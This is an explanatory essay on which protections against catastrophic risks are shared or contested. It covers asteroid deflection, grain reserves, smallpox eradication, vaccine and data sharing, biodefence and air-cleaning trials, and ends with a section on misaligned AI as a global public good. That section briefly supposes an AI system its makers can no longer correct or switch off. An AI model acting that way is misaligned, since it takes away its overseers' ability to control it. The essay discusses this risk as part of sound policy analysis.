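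NASA (2022) had set a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as the minimum for success. Its first measurement was 32 minutes, give or take two, and Thomas and colleagues refined this to 33 minutes, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have caused a change of about seven minutes. The rest came from rock thrown off the surface by the crash, which pushed the asteroid the other way as escaping air pushes a balloon. Engineers express this effect as a factor, β, the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings, which would be 1 without any recoil. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts β between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on how dense Dimorphos is.

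The European Space Agency's Hera probe has now reached Dimorphos and its companion asteroid to study the effects of DART's impact. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), its first images show that DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair. Hera's mission scientist, Michael Kueppers, said in The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) that engineers need this kind of information before they can use the method on another asteroid.

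The DART impact changed Dimorphos's speed along its orbit by only 2.7 millimetres per second, the figure used in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026). Small pushes are useful if they come early. A push along the direction of travel changes the length of the asteroid's year, so the asteroid moves further from its original schedule with every orbit. For a roughly circular orbit, the displacement is about 3 × (change in speed) × (time). A change of one centimetre per second, made ten years ahead, moves the asteroid about 9,500 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres.

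### Could somebody aim one at the Earth?

Sagan and Ostro favoured telescopes to find asteroids but opposed building deflection systems in advance. They argued that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course, which is harder, but not many times harder. Astronomers then knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and roughly one a century would come close enough for somebody to steer it into the Earth. Steering one candidate, 1991 OA, would take about 60 megatons of nuclear explosions. A complete survey would list perhaps 2,000 such asteroids, and one of them would come close enough about every five years.

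A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. Sagan and Ostro put the chance that an asteroid would wreck civilisation in the next century at about one in 5,000. They could not put a number on misuse but thought it probably likelier, and they pointed out that Hitler in 1945 had ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. A survey would give decades of warning, so waiting to build the system would add almost no risk. By their figures, if telescopes find 95 per cent of the dangerous asteroids, the chance that one of the others hits without warning within a century is about one in 100,000, and building early is worthwhile only if it adds less risk than that. Comets give only months of warning, but Sagan and Ostro doubted that any affordable system could stop them.

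Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that an asteroid would make a very bad weapon. It would destroy friends and enemies alike, work only once, and take months or years to arrive in plain view, by which time the political quarrel might be over. The intended victims could also push it away, which is easier than aiming it because they can send it anywhere except the Earth. A group that only wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons cheaper.

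These replies are convincing about governments that want to win something. They are less convincing about a ruler bent on destruction, but such a ruler would probably choose the cheaper weapon. The asteroid can be pushed away again only if somebody besides the attacker can deflect asteroids. So although one supplier of asteroid deflection is enough to guard against natural impacts, two or three would be safer in case one turns hostile.

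DART itself is no threat, because its impact would barely move a large asteroid. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos, so if it were otherwise similar, the same impact would shift it by only nine kilometres over ten years. That is too little to aim it at the Earth or to stop one that size from hitting us. The dilemma concerns stronger methods, especially nuclear ones, which might also be needed to protect against the largest asteroids.

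### A line across the Earth

Smaller asteroids can destroy a city without endangering civilisation. Astronomers discovered one of these, 2024 YR4, at the end of December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide. On 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed 1 per cent, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent, for an impact on 22 December 2032, as Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*.

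Astronomers could not say where the asteroid would fall, but they knew the possible places lay along a narrow strip from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) explains the shape of a similar strip on the Moon. Observers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well but were unsure how far along the orbit it would be. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so arriving slightly early or late would change where the asteroid hit.

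Deflecting an asteroid changes its arrival time, which moves the point of impact along the strip of places it could hit. A strong enough push moves that point off the Earth, but a weaker one can leave it in another country. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for Mumbai, the shortest way to move the impact point off the Earth would have been east, across the rest of India and Bangladesh. The longer way would have been west, across Africa and South America.

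*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) calculated that a spacecraft of only tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched between late 2027 and late 2028, could have shifted the asteroid by 1,000 kilometres by 2032. For most impact points on the strip, that would have changed which country the asteroid hit without making it miss the Earth. An asteroid headed for the middle of the strip must be shifted more than 6,000 kilometres to miss, and engineers can't be sure how far a spacecraft's impact will move it. If they planned for a β of 3.6 and got 2.2, it would move only about three-fifths as far as intended.

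Suppose a mission to save country A has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of pushing the asteroid only partway, so that it hits country C, which has as many people in its path. The expected number of deaths falls by 90 per cent, but C's risk rises from zero to 10 per cent, so A's protection fails the threat test for C. C could reasonably ask for extra spacecraft in reserve, help with evacuation, or a say in which way the asteroid is pushed. Under present arrangements, the launching state could ignore all three requests. It could also decline to launch if the asteroid threatened only foreigners, so this sort of protection is excludable too.

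Countries' interests in where an asteroid lands conflict less as the asteroid gets bigger. A country gains little from moving the impact of a 1.5-kilometre asteroid to another continent, because the darkness and failed harvests would reach it anyway. The benefits of protection are therefore much closer to fully shared for asteroids that matter for existential security than for those that destroy cities.

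New observations soon ruled out an impact on the Earth by asteroid 2024 YR4 but left a 4.3 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out in February 2026, and *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) states that the asteroid cannot hit either body for at least 100 years. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) concludes from this case that governments still need clear rules on who has the mandate to act and whose approval they need.

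### The law on nuclear explosions in space

Some of the most promising methods for dealing with a large asteroid, or one that astronomers find late, need a nuclear device, according to *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020). The usual proposal is to explode the device above the surface, which vaporises a layer of rock and so pushes the rest away. Sagan and Ostro recommended several smaller blasts, because a sudden change in velocity of more than about a metre per second would break the asteroid up.

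Two treaties are obstacles to using a nuclear explosive against an asteroid. Koplow quotes the relevant articles in *Possible Use of a Nuclear Explosive Device in a Planetary Defense Mission*. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids all nuclear explosions in space. A University of Reading blog post suggests that the Outer Space Treaty might allow a nuclear-armed rocket that flies straight from the ground to the asteroid, and calls the Limited Test Ban Treaty the bigger barrier. The Limited Test Ban Treaty binds the United States and Russia, but China and France never joined it.

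The main dispute is whether to write an exception to the ban in advance. Few people think that a government should let humanity die in order to keep a treaty, and the blog post says that Russia has already indicated it would probably act. *Planetary Defense* (2018), a law article, examines several routes around the ban, including withdrawal from the treaties, suspension by consent and authorisation by the UN Security Council. Rules agreed in advance could require joint control and inspection, whereas a government improvising in an emergency would be accountable to nobody. But an Arms Control Association article, also called *Planetary Defense*, warns that any nuclear programme against asteroids would severely strain the limits on nuclear arsenals on Earth. A state could use asteroids as an excuse to test warheads or to keep very large ones.

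One compromise would be to allow nuclear interceptors only after several countries had confirmed that an asteroid was on course to hit Earth. Rivals can't verify why a state keeps an interceptor on standby, but they can check an asteroid's orbit with their own telescopes, so this rule would give much less cover for an arms programme. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response, which matters most for asteroids that astronomers find late.

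### Food without sunlight

Nobody can deflect a supervolcanic eruption the way they might deflect an asteroid. Such an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and its sulphur forms a high-altitude haze that can cool the Earth for years. Dust from a large asteroid impact or soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would also block sunlight. In all three cases most deaths would probably come from hunger, so the most useful protection is a way to produce food in the cold and dark.

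*Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, describes ways to produce food when sunlight is blocked, including growing mushrooms on dead trees, making sugar from plant fibre, and feeding natural gas to bacteria. Once these methods are published, any country can use them without leaving less for others, but countries would compete for the equipment if they all ordered it in the same month.

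Stored food is fully rival. Suppose the world's harvest halves for a year and stocks would feed everyone for three months. Divided evenly, the food would give everyone three-quarters of a normal diet. If a country with a fifth of the world's people and harvest holds half the stocks, it can feed its own population with some left over, while everyone else gets about 66 per cent of a normal diet. Real stocks are distributed somewhat like this, since China holds around half of the world's wheat reserves. Governments also tend to restrict exports when food runs short. India and Vietnam did this with rice in 2008 to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months.

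Whether a country's grain reserves harm others depends largely on when it builds them. If it buys a little extra grain every year, farmers elsewhere can plant more and nobody goes hungry as a result. If it buys the same amount after an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption has darkened the sky, it takes food directly from other people.

### How much of the risk is natural?

*The Precipice* gives Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, which show how much all this protection is worth for existential security.

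| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks, including others not listed** | **1 in 6** |

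The asteroid figure is far below Sagan and Ostro's one in 5,000, partly because they counted disasters from which humanity could recover, and partly because surveys have since found most of the large asteroids and none on course to hit Earth. By Ord's estimates, eliminating asteroid risk would lower the total risk by about one part in 170,000.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural extinction risk from how long our species has survived, which is about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of lasting that long would be only about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. The longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. This record is weaker evidence about the risk of societal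 collapse, because hunter-gatherers who lived through a cold decade did not depend on grain from another continent.

No such record exists for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, and Ord's figures for them are personal judgements. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and many people think his AI estimate is off by more than that. But even if the total human-made risk were a hundred times smaller than he estimates, at one in 600, it would still be about 17 times the natural risk. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics, meaning those nobody designed, at one in 10,000, about 300 times less than the risk from engineered ones.

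## Which protections against pandemics are shared, and which are fought over?

One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, but no country can stop a contagious disease alone, because the disease can return from anywhere it is still spreading. Governments therefore have a direct interest in each other's health measures, though they also compete for some of the same supplies.

### How a neighbour's outbreak crosses the border

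A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. If a new virus has a reproduction number of 3 and Country A cuts transmission by 70 per cent, through some mix of vaccination, masks and cleaner air, the number falls to 0.9. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, so any outbreak in A eventually dies out.

If A's neighbour B does nothing, however, travellers keep bringing the virus into A. Each imported case leads on average to 0.9 further cases, those lead to 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 cases including the imported one. With 100 imported cases a month, A has about 1,000 cases a month for as long as B's epidemic lasts.

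A can improve on this alone. If it cuts transmission by 80 per cent, the reproduction number falls to 0.6 and each imported case leads to only 2.5 cases in all. But going from 70 to 80 per cent might mean closing schools. If B adopts the 70 per cent measures instead, its epidemic dies out too and A stops importing cases from it.

### The campaign against smallpox

The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but cases kept arriving from neighbouring countries despite heavy spending on surveillance and vaccination, according to Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), that only worldwide eradication would let governments stop paying for these measures. He offered an initial 25 million doses of vaccine. His delegation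 was the first the Soviet Union had sent to the Assembly since WHO's founding ten years earlier, as Manela notes in *A Pox on Your Narrative*.

The Assembly backed the idea but provided little money for it. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts spending in the first half of the 1960s at around $0.5 million a year, when vaccinating everybody at risk would have cost about $98 million. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson agreed to fund a smallpox and measles programme in West Africa. The following year the Assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and approved $2.4 million a year for it, with two votes more than the 58 needed. D. A. Henderson, the American who led the campaign, recalls this in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013).

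The intensified campaign against smallpox began on 1 January 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than 80 per cent of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*, and the United States supplied money and many of the epidemiologists. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Cold War first kept the two countries from working together and later encouraged them to, since both wanted an end to imported cases and a practical project for détente. Bhattacharya and Campani think that American accounts give too little credit to the decade before 1967, when national programmes in Asia and Latin America made real progress.

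Health workers fighting smallpox moved from vaccinating whole populations to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. In India, 130,000 of them searched house by house. The number of countries where the disease was always present fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973, and the last natural case appeared in Somalia on 26 October 1977. WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

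Foreign donors spent $98 million on the intensified campaign against smallpox, and the affected countries spent $200 million. Rich countries had been spending about $350 million a year to keep the disease out, so the donors' contribution equaled less than four months of that spending. The Center for Global Development repeats a calculation that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days.

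### Why the last country may not finish the job

Eradication is a weakest-link good, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it, and refugees from civil war brought it back to Bangladesh. According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, the reproduction number falls from *R*₀ to (1 − *p*)*R*₀ when a fraction *p* of a population is immune, so a country has to immunise more than 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its people to push it below 1. That is 67 per cent when *R*₀ is 3 and 83 per cent for polio, where it is about 6. The world eradicates the disease only if the country with the lowest coverage reaches that level.

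Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, countries have little to gain by leaving the work to others. Barrett shows that this does not always hold for eradication. When a country's neighbours vaccinate, fewer infections reach it, so it gains less from vaccinating its own people and may do less of it. The last country with the disease would end it everywhere by eliminating it at home, but it has no reason to count the benefit to anybody else. Suppose that eliminating the disease would cost that country $100 million and save it $60 million, while saving the rest of the world $900 million. The country would refuse, and the others ought to pay it at least the $40 million difference. Barrett concludes that some eradication campaigns need strong international institutions, even when the worldwide benefits far exceed the costs.

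Smallpox eradication nearly failed for lack of funding, even though its worldwide benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that in theory no country had a reason to free-ride, but some were too poor to eliminate the disease themselves. Other countries should have been eager to pay for elimination there, but they contributed little. Public goods with vaguer benefits, such as preparation for a pandemic that may never come, will probably be even harder to fund.

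Eradication passes the scarcity test and nearly passes the threat test, with two complications. First, the virus in the live oral polio vaccine occasionally mutates into a form that spreads and paralyses, so a country that kept using the vaccine after eradication would endanger any country that had stopped vaccinating. Second, countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox once the disease was gone, so most people now alive have little or no immunity, and the virus has become more dangerous in the hands of anyone who still has it. WHO allows one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia to keep stocks, and its members have argued for decades over whether to destroy them.

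### Samples and sequences

Any number of countries can use an early warning about a new virus, and any number of laboratories can copy its genetic sequence, without leaving less for others. On 11 January 2020, a team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Two days later, Moderna had finalized its vaccine design. But governments can withhold such data, and Chinese authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close the day after he published.

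Countries that share data also run risks. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported the omicron variant, and within days other governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa lost tourists after giving everyone else the warning. A government that expects this treatment has a reason to report late or to avoid looking for new variants.

Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, raised a different complaint in 2007. Like other members, it had been sending virus samples to laboratories working with WHO. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She argued that Indonesians were giving away the raw material for a vaccine they would not be able to afford, claimed sovereignty over the viruses, and largely stopped sending samples. Her critics replied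 that without the samples nobody could track how the virus was changing, which put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else.

The dispute led to WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under it, countries keep sharing viruses, and manufacturers that use them pay into a fund and sign contracts to reserve part of their production for WHO in a pandemic. The contracts cover only influenza, so they did not apply to COVID-19.

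A virus sample gives a country little bargaining power, because it loses its value once the virus reaches another country that is willing to share samples, or once somebody publishes the sequence. Poorer countries therefore want promises of vaccines before the next outbreak begins. Rich countries have most of the vaccine factories, so they have less reason to hurry.

Sequence data also mostly pass the threat test. For a few of the most dangerous pathogens, publishing everything might help someone misuse them, and some biosecurity specialists would restrict access to that small part of the data and leave the rest open.

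### Designs and doses

A vaccine design is as easy to copy as a genetic sequence, but its owner has more ways to withhold it. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. In June 2022 its members agreed to a much narrower waiver covering vaccine patents. Moderna had already promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but manufacturers also need know-how that patents don't contain, and Moderna did not offer to teach it. Afrigen, a Cape Town company working with WHO, had to develop its own version of the vaccine from public information. It succeeded in early 2022, after the worst of the shortage was over.

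Countries compete for vaccine doses when supply is short. By November 2020 rich countries with about 14 per cent of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the COVID-19 vaccine doses that manufacturers had promised. In January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had given 39 million doses, while the poorest countries had given 25 doses in total, all in one country. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, depended heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and in March 2021 India held back vaccine exports to deal with an outbreak at home. At the end of that year about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

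According to Tarde's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias*, Tedros said in November 2026 that some countries had secured more doses than they needed while others waited, and that this had caused deaths, prolonged the pandemic and raised the risk of new variants.

Hoarding vaccines may also harm the country that hoards them, because a dose given abroad may prevent some of the cases that travellers would bring home. The strength of this argument depends on the vaccine. Smallpox vaccine stopped transmission, so vaccinating people in neighbouring countries also protected people at home. The COVID-19 vaccines were much better at preventing deaths than infections, especially after omicron, so a minister who sent a dose abroad gave up a clear benefit to a voter at home for a small and uncertain reduction in imported cases. Self-interest can justify giving away surplus doses,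 but it is unlikely to persuade a government to share doses that its own elderly people still need.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 that is meant to settle the exchange in advance. Countries would quickly share pathogens that might cause a pandemic, along with their sequences, and in return would get fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises the terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production as it was produced. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

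Nearly half of the world's people live in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, so a 20 per cent share would be far less than an equal division would give them. It would still be much better than 25 doses, and it would arrive during the shortage, when doses are worth most.

The Assembly left the details to an annex on what WHO calls pathogen access and benefit sharing. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and now have until May 2027. Countries cannot ratify the agreement without the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with a promise to finish by May. The Brazilian co-chair spoke of significant progress on both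 access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and three more rounds are due between January and March.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September round, negotiators had not agreed on which pathogens the system covers, whether to leave out influenza, or which laboratories and sequence databases would take part. The choice of databases affects who pays. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, nobody can show later that a particular company used it, and the company may owe nothing. Scientists who want unrestricted data and governments that want to trace its users therefore have opposing interests, even though both want better vaccines.

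The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would not be a party to the agreement underlying those contracts.

### When protective research looks like preparation for attack

Biodefence, meaning research and equipment to protect people from a deliberate release of disease, is the part of pandemic protection most likely to fail the threat test. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exemption is unavoidable because vaccines and detectors have to be tested against something, and it means that the same sample may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends.

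A military biodefence laboratory has dangerous pathogens, secrecy, high fences and vaccinated staff, and an outsider would expect much the same at a weapons laboratory. Jervis's worst cases are those in which observers cannot tell defence from offence, and the Convention does little to help them because it has no inspectors. In 2001, after six years of talks on a system of declarations and visits, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes. Members exchange yearly reports on their activities, but these are voluntary and many governments send none.

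The Soviet Union exploited this gap even though it was one of the Convention's three official custodians. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines. At its height Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

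Another defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that the programme had turned smallpox into a weapon, though other specialists dispute some of his claims. If he was right, the country that gave the world most of its smallpox vaccine was also preparing to use the virus once people had lost their immunity. President Richard Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but Moscow had no inspectors who could check, and former Soviet officials have said they assumed the United States was cheating too.

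American biodefence has raised similar doubts. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Critics asked how the United States would have reacted if it had found another country doing the same.

In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. They were public-health and veterinary laboratories that the Pentagon had helped to fund under a programme to secure dangerous pathogens left over from the Soviet period. Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The US government has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive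 biological weapons programme. The evidence for Russia's claim was very poor, but no inspection agency existed that could have disproved it to the satisfaction of neutral countries, and help with securing pathogens had itself become grounds for suspicion.

### Defences that work against any germ

Some of this suspicion depends on how specific a defence is. A vaccine against a disease that is not circulating protects a country from an attack with that disease, but it would also let the country use the disease without infecting its own people. If a rival discovers that an army is quietly vaccinating its soldiers against a rare pathogen, the rival may suspect a planned attack. It has less to worry about if the country announces the vaccination and offers the vaccine to everyone.

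Clean indoor air, good masks and laboratories that look for any unfamiliar genetic material in sewage are not specific to one weapon, so they would also help against a germ that nobody has foreseen. This matters because Ord rates engineered pandemics as a far greater existential risk than natural ones. People who favor differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, often rank clean air among their top priorities.

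Such defences carry some risk, because very effective air cleaning would protect an attacker's own population from a disease the attacker had released, much as shelters could protect it from nuclear retaliation. But no government can clean the air of a whole country in secret, and other governments can buy the same equipment. The larger problem is that countries compete for supplies once a pandemic has begun. In the first months of 2020, some 80 countries and territories restricted exports of masks, medical supplies and similar goods. As with grain, a country does less harm by buying masks in quiet years, when its orders keep the factories open.

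Whether cleaning the air prevents much disease is less certain than its supporters tend to suggest. Laboratory tests leave little doubt that filters remove viruses and that germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates them. Researchers have only recently run proper trials in the buildings where people catch diseases:

- Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted ultraviolet units in the common areas of four Australian care homes and alternated six-week periods with the units on and off.
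- Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English homes to use portable filters or carry on as usual.
- Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, analysed air from 200 American classrooms that had either working purifiers or dummies. The samples dated from before the COVID-19 pandemic.
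- Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tried far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that appears safe to shine on people within set limits. They compared two Danish care homes that had the lamps with ten that did not, without assigning them at random.

A ratio of 0.91 in the table means 9 per cent fewer infections than in the comparison group. The range in brackets shows the values that fit the data. If it includes 1, the equipment may have had no effect.

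| Study | Equipment | Outcome | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Ultraviolet units in common areas | Respiratory infections | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
| Hay and colleagues | Filters in common rooms and bedrooms | Respiratory infections | 0.92 (0.64–1.33) |
| Sun and colleagues | Filters in classrooms | Odds of high virus levels in the air | 0.50 (0.08–3.25) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms | Infections treated in hospital | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
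| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | Infections treated in hospital | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

The most impressive figure, an 88 per cent reduction, is the least reliable. It comes from a single home, whose residents were younger than those elsewhere and whose staff cleaned the common rooms every day. The home that also had lamps in the bedrooms did much worse, the opposite of what we would expect if the lamps were responsible. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues point out most of these weaknesses and call the results preliminary until a randomised trial confirms them.

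The two randomised trials in care homes found 8 or 9 per cent fewer infections, but neither could rule out no effect. Shoubridge and colleagues had designed theirs to detect a halving of infections, so it was too small to confirm a modest benefit. In an unplanned analysis of the weekly trend over the whole study, they found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 per cent. The equipment may also have been too weak or in the wrong place. The Australian units left bedrooms untreated, and the English bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting so that residents could sleep. In American classrooms, purifiers removed from the air about one of the three kinds of virus typically present, but Sun and colleagues did not measure whether fewer children fell ill. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a 2026 review, mentions an Italian trial in 95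 classrooms in which purifiers cut absences by 11 per cent.

Better evidence may come soon. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial with 848 units in 12 French nursing homes. Hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in some units, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026.

In the spillover example, a 9 per cent cut in transmission would lower the reproduction number from 3 to about 2.7, which would slow an epidemic slightly but not stop it. Cleaning the air in every school, office and train might do more than cleaning it in one care home, whose residents still catch infections from staff and visitors, but no trial has tested that. Combining measures would also help, because their effects multiply. Four independent measures that each cut transmission by 26 per cent would together cut it by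 70 per cent and lower the reproduction number to 0.9. None of the randomised care-home trials has shown that air cleaning can achieve a 26 per cent cut.

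## Is protection against misaligned AI a shared good?

Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, is the only danger that Ord rates above an engineered pandemic. In the worst case, the system would be so capable that its makers could no longer correct it or switch it off. The damage would not be confined to the country that built it, so a government would gain little if the accident happened in a rival's laboratory instead of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

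Methods for keeping AI systems under control also look easy to share, since any laboratory could copy them, much as any factory could copy a vaccine design. A government that gives away such a method can still use it, and faces less risk from foreign laboratories that adopt it.

As with asteroids, this reasoning is strongest for the largest disasters. Suppose an AI system ruined the electricity grid of the country that built it but caused no damage elsewhere. A rival would lose some trade but might gain considerable relative power, so it would have had little reason to help prevent the accident.

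### A carve-out for safety

In September 2024, computer scientists from China and the West met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to the host's report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The meeting's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that AI safety is a global public good because the risks are global. It asks states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over what AI can do.

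Under the statement's proposals, national authorities would register powerful models, report incidents to each other and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. Developers would have to present a safety case before releasing a model above a set level of capability. This would be a quantitative argument good enough to convince other scientists, and independent auditors would check it. Governments and philanthropists would also pay for research on safety and on verification, which covers ways for one party to check another's claims. The statement proposes that this funding reach a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints a version that sets the target at a third.

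Gardels compares the meeting to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms-control treaties. But the Venice scientists spoke for themselves, and no government has carried out their main proposals.

Other expert groups have taken similar positions. ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024), from a workshop at Peking University, says that countries competing to lead in AI need not compete over the foundations of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers around the world agree on, says that treating AI as a race between powers is not in the interest of any nation's population. Governments have often acted otherwise. *Advancing a Global Framework for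 AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises some countries for using export controls and technological blockades to put their own security above the common good. A government accused of this could reply that the same chips serve safety research and weapons design, and that nobody has shown it how to share chips for safety research without also helping weapons design.

### The good and its tools

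*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) offers a way to sort out such disagreements by separating a core good, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools that help provide it, such as testing methods, technical standards and research staff. In climate policy, a stable climate is the core good and an agreement to cut emissions is a tool. The core good is a public good in the economist's sense, but its tools can be rival or excludable. For example, everyone benefits from the eradication of smallpox, but each dose of vaccine used to achieve it could go to only one person.

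The distinction explains how a government can sincerely want AI to be safe and still refuse to share a safety tool. Blomquist and colleagues expect some countries to keep such tools private to preserve a technological advantage, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. In their view, the core good is still just as public.

The paper also discusses drawbacks of the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may escape blame for neglecting it. Companies may invest less in safety if they expect to have to give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development, as many feared limits on emissions would. The paper raises these as research questions and does not try to measure them.

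### Harm that reached outsiders
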